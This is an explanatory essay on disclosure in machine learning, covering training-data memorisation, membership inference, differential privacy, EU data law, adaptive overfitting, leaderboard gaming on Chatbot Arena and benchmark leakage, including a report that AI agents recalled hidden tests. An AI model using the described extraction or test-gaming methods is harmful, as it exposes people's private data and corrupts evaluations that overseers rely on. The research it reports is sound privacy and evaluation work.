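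*Beyond Disclosure* (2026) notes that OpenAI's early model GPT-2 could reproduce people's contact details word for word. It lists factors that make memorisation more likely or easier to detect, including larger models, longer prompts, and text that is duplicated or rare. Duplication gives a model more chances to learn a passage. A model can predict the end of a common phrase from general knowledge of the language, but it can predict a rare string such as a telephone number only by storing it.

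Books make a good test of memorisation because researchers already have the full text. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B, whose weights Meta has published, had memorised almost all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Given a few words of the first line, it generated a near-exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1.

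The same model had hardly memorised *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel that was also in its training data. The 50-token stretches that the model would reproduce at least once in 100 tries covered 91% of *Harry Potter* but 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*. Memorisation also depends on the developer. By a slightly looser measure, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 49% of *The Alchemist*, while models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba had memorised 4% and 6%.

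These results don't mean that a model has stored a typical patient's notes, because a private record may appear in the training data only once, whereas many websites quote *Harry Potter*. But they do show why a low average is little comfort to an individual. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from the collection, yet it had memorised some entire books.

### Memorised or merely predictable

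A model may produce a sentence from its training data without having memorised it, because the sentence was easy to guess. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how often this happens. They used OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, and gave it the beginnings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages it was trained on and 5,000 similar passages written later. They checked whether the model's most likely continuation matched the original exactly.

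| Length of continuation | Match rate, training passages | Match rate, later passages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

The model could not have memorised the later passages, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation at 10 tokens was ordinary predictability. At 50 tokens the later passages produced only one match, which contained text that had been in the training data after all. An exact match is therefore good evidence of memorisation when it is long but weak evidence when it is short.

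The same comparison can reveal memorised text that the model would never produce in practice. Llama 3.1 70B gave 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* a higher probability than anything in a later novel by the same author. But some of those probabilities were close to 10⁻²¹. Someone making a thousand attempts a second would need nearly seven times the age of the universe for a 95% chance of producing a passage that unlikely. Only 12.3% of the book was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts.

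A developer's decision to release weights affects both what people can confirm about the training data and what they can newly learn from it. Someone who has the weights can calculate the exact probability of any text, however small, so they may be able to confirm that the model has memorised a passage it would never write, but only if they already have the passage. To learn something new about a person, they depend on what the model will actually produce. Publishing the weights makes this easier too, because it removes any limit on the number of attempts and any filter the company places on the model's answers.

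Ordinary use reveals much less. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared the outputs of three open models with their complete training data. At most 0.03% of the outputs were copies of at least 50 tokens when the prompts were ordinary sentences, compared with 0.14–0.52% when the prompts were the beginnings of training documents. With no prompt, or just one common word, the share was usually similar to the latter or higher, but most of the copied text was software licences, code and templates. A user who isn't looking for personal information is therefore unlikely to come across a long memorised passage about someone.

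### Testing whether a record was in the training data

Just revealing that a record was in the training data can be harmful. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with HIV, anyone who learns that a neighbour's record was included has learned the neighbour's diagnosis. Using a model to work out whether a record was in its training data is called membership inference. The person doing it must already have the record, or most of it.

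A good test of whether a record was in a model's training data compares the model's error on that record with the errors of similar models trained without it. The comparison is needed because some records are easy for any model. Suppose a model has an error of 1.5 on a routine note and 3.0 on an unusual one, while similar models trained without these notes have errors of about 1.6 and 4.0. The unusual note is much more likely to have been in the training data, even though the model's error on it is higher, because that error is much lower than the other models' error on the same note.

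Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran this kind of test on a scale nobody had tried before. They trained more than 4,000 language models with up to a billion weights, using 128 comparison models for each test. They report the AUC, the probability that the test scores a random training record higher than a random record from outside the training data. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

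For models that saw each record once, as is common in large training runs, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699, and was only 0.553 for the largest model. Repetition made the test more successful. When a model with 140 million weights went through its data ten times, the AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the last.

Simpler tests that use no comparison models often do little better than guessing. Some researchers had reported AUCs of about 0.8 for such tests, but their examples of text outside the training data dated from after the model's training ended. A test can then succeed by detecting mentions of recent events, without using any information about the model. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) concludes that the success of these methods depends on the model's size, the data and the method of evaluation.

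These results don't show that the largest commercial models are safe, since training 128 copies of one would be far too expensive. Membership inference also measures something different from memorisation. Of the 1,000 records that Hayes and colleagues' test considered most likely to be in one model's training data, 713 really were. But the model was unlikely to output any of those 713, and even the easiest to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts.

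### Why false positives matter

An AUC is an average, so it can hide serious harm to a few people. A test that identifies one in every thousand training records with certainty and guesses about the rest has an AUC of almost exactly 0.5, yet it completely exposes the person behind each record it identifies. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) therefore follows earlier research in measuring the share of training records a test finds when its false-positive rate, the share of outside records it wrongly flags, is very low, for example 0.1%.

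*What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) gives results for Llama 3.1 70B after further training on Asclepius, a collection of synthetic clinical notes. The paper's own test had an AUC of 0.774, but at a false-positive rate of 1%, it found only 6.6% of the training notes. A rival test, which compares the model with a reference model, found 12.2%.

What a 12.2% success rate means for patients depends on how many of the tested records were really in the training data. Suppose someone tests 10,000 records:

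| Records that were in the training data | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 610 | 50 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 122 | 90 | 58% |
| 100 | 12 | 99 | 11% |

A positive result is strong evidence if the tester has good reason to suspect that a patient's record was used to train the model. But if the tester searches a whole city's records, most of the people flagged will not have been in the training data. A false-positive rate of 10% or 20% would make the test look much better at finding training records, but the flags in the last row would then be almost worthless.

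### What an explanation gives away

A bank might keep its data and weights secret and give each applicant only a decision and an explanation. Datta, Nissani and colleagues (2022), in *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI*, report that explanations showing how much each input mattered can still make membership inference possible. Reza Shokri, Martin Strobel and Yair Zick demonstrated this by calculating explanations for records from inside and outside the training data and checking whether the explanations alone could be used to tell the two groups apart. Explanations based on derivatives, such as the heat-maps described earlier, often could. Explanations made by varying the input and watching the output revealed less.

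A very small model shows how this can happen. Suppose it multiplies each input xᵢ by a weight wᵢ, adds up the results, and converts the sum into a probability p with the standard S-shaped logistic function. The heat-map's number for each input is

∂p/∂xᵢ = wᵢ × p(1 − p)

If p is 0.99, every number in the heat-map is 0.0099 times the corresponding weight. If p is 0.7, it is 0.21 times the weight, about 21 times as large. A faint heat-map therefore means the model is very confident, and models tend to be more confident about records they were trained on. By sending the heat-map, the bank reveals its model's confidence even if the letter to the applicant gives only the decision. In this model, the bank could hide the clue by rescaling every heat-map to the same overall strength. A deep network's heat-map has a more complicated pattern, so rescaling may not be enough.

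Explanations can also consist of examples. A lender might tell an applicant that the model refused the loan because three similar borrowers defaulted, and show their records. This reveals part of the training data to the applicant, and someone who submits many slightly different applications could collect more of it. Shokri and colleagues found that they could reconstruct significant parts of a training set from such explanations, and that minorities and unusual cases were at greater risk. If a person has few close neighbours in the data, their record is likely to appear whenever someone asks about a similar case.

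Weller described a conflict within a single user, who wants both privacy and an explanation. The conflict can also arise between two people, when an applicant has a good claim to an explanation that would harm someone else.

### Differential privacy

The main technical defence limits what anyone could learn about a single record, whatever method they use. Let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in only one record. The procedure has (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outcomes,

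P[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) in S] + δ

If ε and δ are both 0, the record has no effect on the result and the model can't learn anything from it. Larger values allow the record more influence. Developers choose an extremely small δ because it roughly represents the chance that the guarantee fails.

When ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.4. If S is the set of trained models for which a membership test would flag a particular record, and we ignore δ, then under the definition the test can flag the record at most 7.4 times as often when it is in the data as when it isn't. With a false-positive rate of 1%, no test can find more than 7.4% of the training records, so this guarantee would have ruled out the 12.2% in the study of clinical notes. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the limit is 0.74%.

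The same limit applies to how much studying the model can change a person's beliefs. With ε = 2, someone who thinks there is a 1% chance that a neighbour took part can become at most about 7% sure, but someone who starts at 50% can reach 88%, so this limit is not especially strict.

To obtain such a guarantee, the training program calculates separately how each example in a batch would change the weights. It shrinks any change above a fixed size so that an unusual record can't have a large effect. It then updates the weights using the sum of these changes plus random noise, which hides whatever effect the record still has.

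The guarantee also covers anything that someone later calculates from the weights. A bank could therefore publish heat-maps from a privately trained model without weakening the guarantee. But it could not explain a decision by publishing the records of similar borrowers, because those come directly from the original data.

### What private training costs

The noise that hides individual records also hides rare facts. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion weights, trained from the start with differential privacy at an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about one in ten billion. When Google gave the model the first 50 tokens of training passages, it found no sign that the model had memorised the next 50. But VaultGemma answered only about 11% of the questions in TriviaQA, a general knowledge test, compared with about 40% for Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of the same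 size trained without differential privacy. Google estimated that private training produces models about as useful as non-private models from five years earlier.

VaultGemma's guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than to each person. If a person's details appear in ten sequences, the limit for all ten together uses 10 × ε. With ε = 2, that gives e²⁰, or about 485 million, which is too high to provide any protection. Protecting individual sequences may be acceptable for a medical dataset where each patient has one short record. It is harder to apply to text from the web, where a person's name can appear on many pages and other people's messages may reveal their secrets. As Datta and colleagues point out, a language model that respects privacy would have to reveal information only in the right context and to the right people, which a limit on individual records cannot express.

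Small groups also lose the most accuracy, because the noise needed to hide one person is large relative to the group's size. Datta and colleagues cite an analysis which found that the method the United States adopted for its 2020 census reduced the reported population of Native American reservations with fewer than 5,000 people by an average of 34%. Governments use such counts to distribute money for roads and schools.

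A common compromise is to train a model normally on public text and use differential privacy only for a final stage on sensitive records. This usually reduces accuracy much less than using differential privacy throughout, because the model has already learned the language. But it doesn't protect people in the public text, and the audit of CommonPool found personal information in that kind of data.

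### Disclosures that contain no personal data

Developers can disclose a great deal without any of these risks. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) want companies to be more open about how they obtained their data, how they manage risks and protect their weights, how they tested a model before release, and how people use it. They argue that the vast majority of this information contains nothing personal. For example, a company can name the sources of its training data without publishing a single record. They make exceptions for companies' internal training data and detailed usage records.

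Companies could disclose much more of this kind of information than they do, and privacy can't explain most of what they withhold. Bommasani and colleagues cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which major developers averaged 32% for openness about their data sources and 15% for openness about their models' effects on society.

This is a good reply to companies that cite privacy as a reason to disclose nothing, but it doesn't answer Vilone and Longo, who objected to publishing everything. Some questions also require the records themselves rather than a summary of sources, such as whether a hospital's data contains more errors for one group of patients than for another. De Laat would give full access to oversight bodies, but not to the public, mainly for such cases.

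### When European law treats a model as personal data

If weights can contain personal information, publishing them may be subject to the same laws as publishing a list of names. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that a language model does not store personal data, even though its answers may contain some. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, did not accept this as a general rule. In Opinion 28/2024, adopted that December, it said regulators must decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous.

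Under the opinion, a model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training set directly from the model is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of obtaining such data by asking it questions, whether on purpose or by accident. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

By this standard, a model that repeats a private person's telephone number when asked is not anonymous. A passage that would appear only once in 10²¹ attempts probably doesn't change whether a model is anonymous by itself. Membership inference is harder to classify because it reveals something about a person without producing any text about them, but the Board lists it among the attacks a model should be able to resist.

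The Board expects regulators to assess a publicly downloadable model differently from one that only a company's employees can use, since the public can try many more methods of extracting personal data. The same weights might therefore count as anonymous inside a company and as personal data once they are online. In that case, the company needs a legal basis for publishing them, and people in the training data may have a right to have their information erased. The company can retrain its own copy, but it can't change copies that others have already downloaded.

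## How tuning to displayed examples harms performance on others

Vilone and Longo's last objection to full visibility is that it might lead a researcher to tune a model to specific instances and so worsen its performance on others, but they offer no data for this.

Publishing a model and its training data reveals nothing new to its developer, but disclosure can still affect tuning in two ways. Users who can see a system's failures may publicise a few, which gives the developer a reason to fix those first. And if test examples are public, every developer can adjust its models to them.

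### Fitting the accidents

Suppose a network that detects tumours makes mistakes on 12 of 100 displayed scans. Four of the mistakes are missed tumours on scans that happen to have a bright mark in one corner. The developer retrains the network to report more tumours when the mark is present, which corrects all four mistakes. But if the mark has nothing to do with tumours, the network will also raise false alarms on other marked scans, which may not be among the 100. The developer sees the score rise from 88 to 92 and repeats the process with the eight remaining mistakes.

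A developer can make the same mistake without looking at a single scan. Suppose it has 20 versions of a network and keeps the one that scores best on those 100 scans. One version is right on 80% of all scans and the other 19 are right on 78%. With only 100 scans, luck typically moves a score by about 4 points. If the versions make their mistakes independently, the winner will score about 86 on average, and the chance that it is one of the worse versions is roughly nine in ten. The developer will then probably overestimate its network's accuracy by about 8 points, and lose 2 points of real accuracy by passing over the better version.

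When a false gain comes from repeatedly adjusting a model in response to the same examples, researchers call it adaptive overfitting.

Studying individual examples can also make a model more general. Weller mentions a system that reliably told wolves from huskies in tests, but explanations of how it classified single photographs suggested that it was relying on snow in the background. A developer who learns this can add training photographs of wolves without snow, which should improve the model's performance on many pictures that were never displayed. Correcting a displayed mistake without finding its cause can harm performance on other examples.

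### A thousand comparisons on 10,000 examples

Developers usually measure performance on a holdout set, which is data they keep out of training. If a developer chooses k models before seeing any scores and tests them all on n holdout examples, the simplest generalisation bound described earlier applies to them. With probability at least 1 − δ, no score differs from the model's true accuracy by more than this:

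largest error ≤ √(ln(2k/δ) / (2n))

With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.014 for one model, 0.023 for 1,000 models and 0.030 for a million. A holdout set therefore stays accurate through very many comparisons, provided the developer chooses them in advance.

The calculation fails if earlier scores influence which models the developer tries next. According to *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019), the worst-case error then grows like √(k/n) for k models and n examples. For 1,000 models and 10,000 examples this is about 0.32, though the formula leaves out a constant factor.

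A deliberate attack makes the extra error easy to see. Suppose the holdout set consists of 10,000 yes-or-no questions with hidden answers. Someone who knows nothing about the subject submits 1,000 lists of random answers and receives a score for each. The lists all score close to 50%, typically about 0.4 points above or below. The attacker reverses every answer in the lists that scored below 50%, so the lists now agree with the hidden answers about 50.4% of the time. The attacker then answers each question by majority vote of the 1,000 lists. This combines the lists' small advantages over chance and matches about 60% of the hidden answers. On new questions, the same method would be right only half the time.

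The false gain is 10 points, more than four times the limit for comparisons fixed in advance, even though only the last of the 1,001 submissions depended on earlier scores. An honest developer wouldn't submit random answers, but Feldman and colleagues point out that the final step resembles ordinary methods of combining models.

They also found that the attack is harder when each question has many possible answers. With m possible labels, an attacker who starts with no knowledge needs at least roughly m times as many submissions to get the same false gain. On ImageNet, which has 50,000 test images and 1,000 labels, their best attack gained only about 3 points from 5,000 submissions, even with a good model to narrow down the likely labels.

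### The reusable holdout

Adaptive overfitting depends on how much each score reveals about the holdout set. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, therefore proposed a program called Thresholdout that controls access to it. The developer can use the training set freely, but must send each model to the program, which follows these steps:

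1. It calculates the model's score on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. If the two scores are close, it returns the training score, which the developer could have calculated anyway.
3. If they are far apart, it returns the holdout score with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The program also adds noise to the threshold that separates "close" from "far apart". Together, the two kinds of noise provide differential privacy, which here protects holdout examples instead of people's records. Because no single example can influence the answers much, the developer can't learn its peculiarities from them. The number of models the program can handle grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as few enough of the models overfit to the training set. Feldman and colleagues put the worst-case error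 of such noisy methods at roughly k^(1/4)/√n, which is 0.056 for k = 1,000 models and n = 10,000 examples, again without the constant.

Dwork and colleagues tested the idea on data with nothing in it to learn. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random measurements and a label chosen by coin flip, so no classifier could truly be right more than half the time. A simulated analyst selected 500 measurements that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, and combined them in a vote. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on both sets. When the analyst could reach the holdout set only through Thresholdout, this overfitting disappeared, although the reported scores could be off by up to 4 points. (The settings in the experiment were looser than those in the proof, so it shows that the method can work in practice but does not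 test the guarantee itself.)

Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed a simpler rule, the Ladder, which announces a new score only when a model clearly beats the best one so far. They also suggested that researchers may follow this rule without knowing it, because they tend to build on clear improvements and ignore everything else. If so, ordinary research should cause much less adaptive overfitting than the worst case.

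### Rebuilding ImageNet and CIFAR-10

By 2019, researchers had been testing models on the same ImageNet and CIFAR-10 images for almost ten years, and had often used those images to choose their models' settings. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked how much of the apparent progress was real. They collected 10,000 new images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and tested a decade's worth of models on both new sets.

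Accuracy fell by 11–14 points on ImageNet and 3–15 points on CIFAR-10. Four of the models illustrate the pattern:

| Test and model | Original images | New images | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, older method (random features) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet, best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

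The newer models tended to have smaller drops, which suggests that adaptive overfitting was not the cause. Their designers could draw on more years of results from the same images, so adaptive overfitting should have given them the largest drops. The order of the models also hardly changed. The best CIFAR-10 model stayed first, and the best ImageNet model fell to third.

Recht and colleagues think that the new images were slightly harder. They had asked paid workers to select the images that matched each label, and built three new ImageNet test sets that differed in how many workers had selected each image. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was about 12 points lower on the set whose selection rates most closely matched the original's, but 2 points higher on the set of images that workers selected most often. All three sets contained correctly labelled images from the same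 website, so small choices in assembling a test set can change scores by as much as ten years of reuse might have.

However, the best CIFAR-10 model's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while the older method's did not quite double, so the newer model looks less robust if we compare relative increases in error instead of percentage points. Recht and colleagues also acknowledge that reusing the test set could have inflated every model's score by about the same amount, which their method can't detect. But the results rule out the most serious possibility, that years of progress applied only to the old images.

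Competitions on the website Kaggle provide a cleaner comparison, because competitors see their scores on one holdout set during the contest and Kaggle ranks them on another at the end. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al.) examined more than a hundred of these competitions and found little evidence of severe overfitting.

### Tuning every model on the test set

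Textbooks forbid choosing a model's settings, such as its step size, on the same data used for its published score, but many developers have done so. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models to measure the harm. For each of 40 combinations of model design and task, they ran 30 trials of 30 randomly chosen settings each. They compared the setting that did best on the test set with the one that did best on a separate validation set.

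Tuning on the test set raised the reported scores on all five tasks, but the gain was often small compared with the variation from splitting the data differently. In many cases, tuning with and without the test set picked the same model. The ranking of the designs barely changed when every design was tuned on the test set.

These results fit the formula for comparisons fixed in advance, since the settings were random and no score influenced the next choice. They provide little evidence about what happens when a developer studies each result before deciding what to try next. Fregonara and colleagues also warn against comparing a model tuned on the test set with one that wasn't. They cite a 2026 study in which a single model, deliberately tuned on the test data, reached the top ranks of leaderboards for predicting the properties of drugs.

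### Private entries on Chatbot Arena

Developers of language models don't always compete on equal terms. On Chatbot Arena, visitors type a prompt, compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Because visitors keep asking new questions, tuning to them ought to be difficult. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, identified two ways of doing it. (Several of them work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.)

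A developer can submit many versions of a model privately and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. To see how much luck alone could contribute, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. If 27 equally good versions each had that margin of error, treated as a 95% interval, the highest score would be about 20 points above the true level on average. Real versions differ in quality, so choosing the best can also produce a real improvement, but the published score will still tend to be too high.

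The other way is to train on what visitors ask. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-weight model on different mixtures of data. They tested the copies on questions from the Arena, with GPT-4o as the judge and a Llama model as the opponent, and on MMLU, a general test of knowledge:

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena questions | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
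| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

This is close to a direct test of Vilone and Longo's claim. More Arena data doubled the win rate on Arena questions, while the other score fell by only 0.6 to 2.1 points, and fell less with 70% Arena data than with 30%. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the gain did not carry over to other tasks than that the Arena data damaged the model. The gain may even be useful to a company whose customers resemble the Arena's visitors.

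The visitors don't represent everyone, however. Singh and colleagues suspect that many are software developers who favour puzzles, such as how many r's are in "strawberry". A company could train its model to answer that famous question without making it better at counting letters in other words.

Access to the examples is also unequal. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. Publishing all the data would remove this advantage but also let every developer tune its models to the same visitors.

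### Leaked questions and reworded ones

A developer may also tune a model to test questions by accident, if they end up in its training data, where the model can memorise them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined 20 benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. Some base models (those that have not yet gone through the later stages of training) could reproduce whole test questions and reference answers that were not in the prompt. When the researchers gave no credit for leaked questions, some models' scores fell substantially and the ranking changed.

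This correction is probably too harsh, since a model might have solved some of the leaked questions without having memorised them. But the change in the ranking matters because the rebuilt photograph tests left rankings almost unchanged. A leak helps only the models that memorised the questions, whereas years of shared research on the same photographs seem to have affected most models similarly.

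Rewording the questions is another way to check. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tested 34 language models on paraphrased questions from six benchmarks. The rankings stayed largely the same, but the results suggested that benchmarks overstate what the models can do. A model may fail on a reworded question because it memorised the original or because it is sensitive to phrasing, so a lower score on the paraphrases doesn't prove that the originals leaked.

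Someone choosing between two models may need only their ranking, but a hospital that wants to know how many tumours a network will miss needs an accurate score.

### More feedback, more false winners

The Ladder works by keeping most results secret. This becomes difficult when a benchmark reports several abilities, because users care about different ones and no single model is best for all of them. Suppose model A gets 10% of mathematics questions and 90% of law questions wrong, model B gets 40% of each wrong, and model C gets 90% of mathematics questions and 10% of law questions wrong. If developers submit them in that order and the two subjects count equally, only B improves on an earlier model's overall score. But a lawyer will prefer C. A leaderboard that serves every kind of user has to announce all three results, and each announcement reveals something about the test set.

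Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, proved how quickly this weakens the protection. With a fixed number of criteria, the test set needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, k. But once the number of criteria is proportional to log k, the test set must grow with √k, which is as bad as answering every adaptive question in full.

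They also attacked four real language model benchmarks, using a method similar to the majority vote of random lists. Instead of random answers, they submitted random rules for sending each prompt to one of two language models, then combined the rules according to the feedback. They held back part of the test data to check whether any improvement in score carried over to it.

When the leaderboard showed only new records for the overall score, the attack produced a false winner in 49% of trials on average. A false winner ranked first on the reused data but not on the held-back data. When the leaderboard also showed the task-by-task results of every entry that no earlier entry had matched or beaten on every task, the average rose to 95%. On one benchmark, HELM Lite, the rate rose from under 1% to 99%. The 90th percentile of the gap between scores on the reused and held-back data, averaged over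 the four benchmarks, also rose from 4.1 to 8.4 points.

This evidence comes closest to supporting the idea that displaying *more* causes the harm. But the attacks were deliberate and used up to 32,768 submissions. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem occurs in ordinary development.

### Neuron labels that fit one dataset

Researchers can make the same mistake with explanations. If they choose a neuron's label to fit the ten passages that activate it most, the label's fit to those passages is no evidence that it is correct.

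A neuron's explanation can also change with the dataset. Suppose a neuron responds to the letter é. In a multilingual encyclopaedia, the ten strongest passages may all be in French, so the researcher labels the neuron "French text". Fresh passages from the same encyclopaedia may seem to confirm this if most passages with many é's are French. But on English restaurant menus, the neuron would respond to "café", "purée" and "sautéed", and the label would nearly always be wrong.

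Testing on new passages from the same source can show that a label fits only chance features of the original ten, but finding the mistake about é requires passages from a different source. The ImageNet researchers similarly had to separate the effect of reusing the old images from the effect of changing the kind of image.

A label based on coincidence would usually fail Goodfire's test, in which a judge model wrote new text from the neurons' descriptions. But "French text" could pass, because almost any long French passage the judge wrote would contain é.

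A researcher who rewrites a label after each failed check is also tuning it to the passages used for checking. If the researcher instead writes 20 candidate labels in advance and tests them all on 1,000 fresh passages, the formula for fixed comparisons gives 95% confidence that every label's measured accuracy is within about 6 percentage points of its true accuracy. A new label written in response to those scores needs to be tested on another set of passages.

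### What a hidden test set prevents

Displaying test examples causes a different harm from reusing them. A company can test a finished model once, publish the score, and then publish every question and answer without making that score less valid. The harm is to later tests, because the next model's training data may include the questions.

Reuse can do harm even if nobody outside the testing organisation sees an example, since the attacker with the random lists needed only the scores. Feldman and colleagues note that their upper limits on false gains apply even to an attacker who can see the questions but not the answers. Those limits assume that the attacker knows nothing about the subject, but someone who can read the questions may be able to answer them and train a model on those answers.

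Displaying the answers as well makes cheating far quicker. A score on 10,000 yes-or-no questions can take 10,001 values, so it conveys at most about 13.3 bits. If both answers are equally likely, the complete answer key contains 10,000 bits. Even an attacker using the best possible strategy would need at least 750 scores to work out the whole key, whereas anyone can copy a published key immediately.

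A hidden test set prevents copying but only slows adaptive overfitting. Organisers can slow it further by limiting the number of entries, announcing only clear improvements or rounding the scores. Rounding to whole percentages would double the minimum number of scores in the example to about 1,500. Secrecy can also fail. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports signs that AI agents have recalled hidden tests.

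Even so, keeping the test set hidden mostly resolves Vilone and Longo's objection. A developer can publish its code, weights and training data while an independent organisation keeps the test questions, so the risk of tuning to displayed examples is a reason to withhold only the test. Outsiders can't check hidden questions for wrong answers or bias towards one developer, but the organisation can publish each set once it stops using it.

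## Simpler models, testing and limited disclosure as substitutes

As alternatives to an opaque network or full public release, developers can build a model that people can understand, rely on a network's test performance, or give each group of people only the information it needs.

### Adding up curves

A generalised additive model learns a separate function of each input and adds up the results:

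y = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

The constant b is the starting point, and each f can be a curve of any shape, whereas in a linear model every f is a straight line. Because the inputs don't interact, anyone can plot f₁ and read off how much a given value of x₁ adds to the prediction, whatever the other inputs are. If the model predicts a probability p, y is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)).

The pneumonia case that Lipton recounts involved a model of this kind. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) used the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, about 11% of whom had died. In its model, being under 50 contributes −0.25 and being 85 or older about +0.35. If b is −2.1, which corresponds to a risk of 11%, and all the other terms are 0, the predicted risk is about 9% for a 40-year-old and 15% for a 90-year-old. If asthma contributes −0.3, the predicted risk for a 90-year-old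 with asthma falls to only 11%, and a hospital might wrongly send that patient home.

A doctor who looks at the asthma graph can see the problem and set the term to zero, which restores the 15%. Caruana and colleagues also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk, perhaps again because those patients got earlier or more aggressive treatment. The heart rate graph exposed a quirk in the records, which gave a rate of 0 for 91% of patients because staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal.

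An earlier project had trained neural networks on the same problem in the 1990s. They were the most accurate models, but the researchers considered them too risky for patients after a separate, rule-based model learned that asthma lowers risk. The networks had presumably learned this too. The researchers knew several ways to correct that mistake, but they couldn't tell what else might need correcting. For example, a network might have learned that pregnant women are at low risk because they, like asthma patients, receive extra care.

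Editing a graph still takes judgement. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes a tool that lets people redraw the curves of a similar pneumonia model. The model's predicted risk jumped by 4.89% between the ages of 86 and 87, so the researchers smoothed the curve from 81 to 87. They set the risk for asthma patients to average, though one could argue that it should be higher. No one can determine the right value from the data alone, because almost all the asthma patients in it received the treatment that protected them.

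Caruana and colleagues also included terms for pairs of inputs, which people can view as coloured maps. One such term is enough to compute XOR, since x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ gives the right answer for all four inputs. The pneumonia model used 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, making 56 graphs in all. Its AUC, which measures how well it separates patients who died from survivors, was 0.858. Logistic regression, which is linear in the log-odds, reached 0.843. Earlier neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this data, so the additive model roughly matched them.

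### Does an understandable model cost accuracy?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Rudin had worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid from records going back to the 1890s. When the data were held fixed, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Reading the models led to much larger gains, because it exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from. In the end, the most accurate models were small ones with meaningful inputs.

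In Rudin's other main example, three if-then rules based on age and number of past crimes predicted new arrests as accurately as COMPAS did with more than 130 items. Having fewer entries also reduces the chance of a typing error. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, independently of one another, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of containing a mistake, compared with 3% for a form with three. But Rudin sees no clear way for a company to profit from such a simple, open model, so developers may prefer complicated ones even when they are no better.

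Simple models may do well because, on many problems, a large number of different models have almost the lowest possible error. The 50 ResNets described earlier were a small example. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that the larger this set is, the more likely it is to include a model that people can understand. They find "no scientific evidence for a general tradeoff" between accuracy and interpretability when developers can also use what they learn from a model to improve the data.

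They distinguish tables, where each column means something by itself (like a patient's age or number of strokes), from raw data such as images and text, where a single pixel or word carries little information. They report that most algorithms are about equally accurate on tables.

Newer comparisons suggest that this is nearly right but a little too generous to simple models. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 models on 51 carefully chosen tables, using chess-style Elo ratings. The best additive model was rated 1,292 and the top model overall 1,569, so the top model should win about 83% of their direct comparisons. But the additive model should win 84% of the time against a standard random forest, which combines many decision trees. Elo ratings depend on how often a model wins, not by how much, so a model could lose most comparisons and still be almost as accurate.

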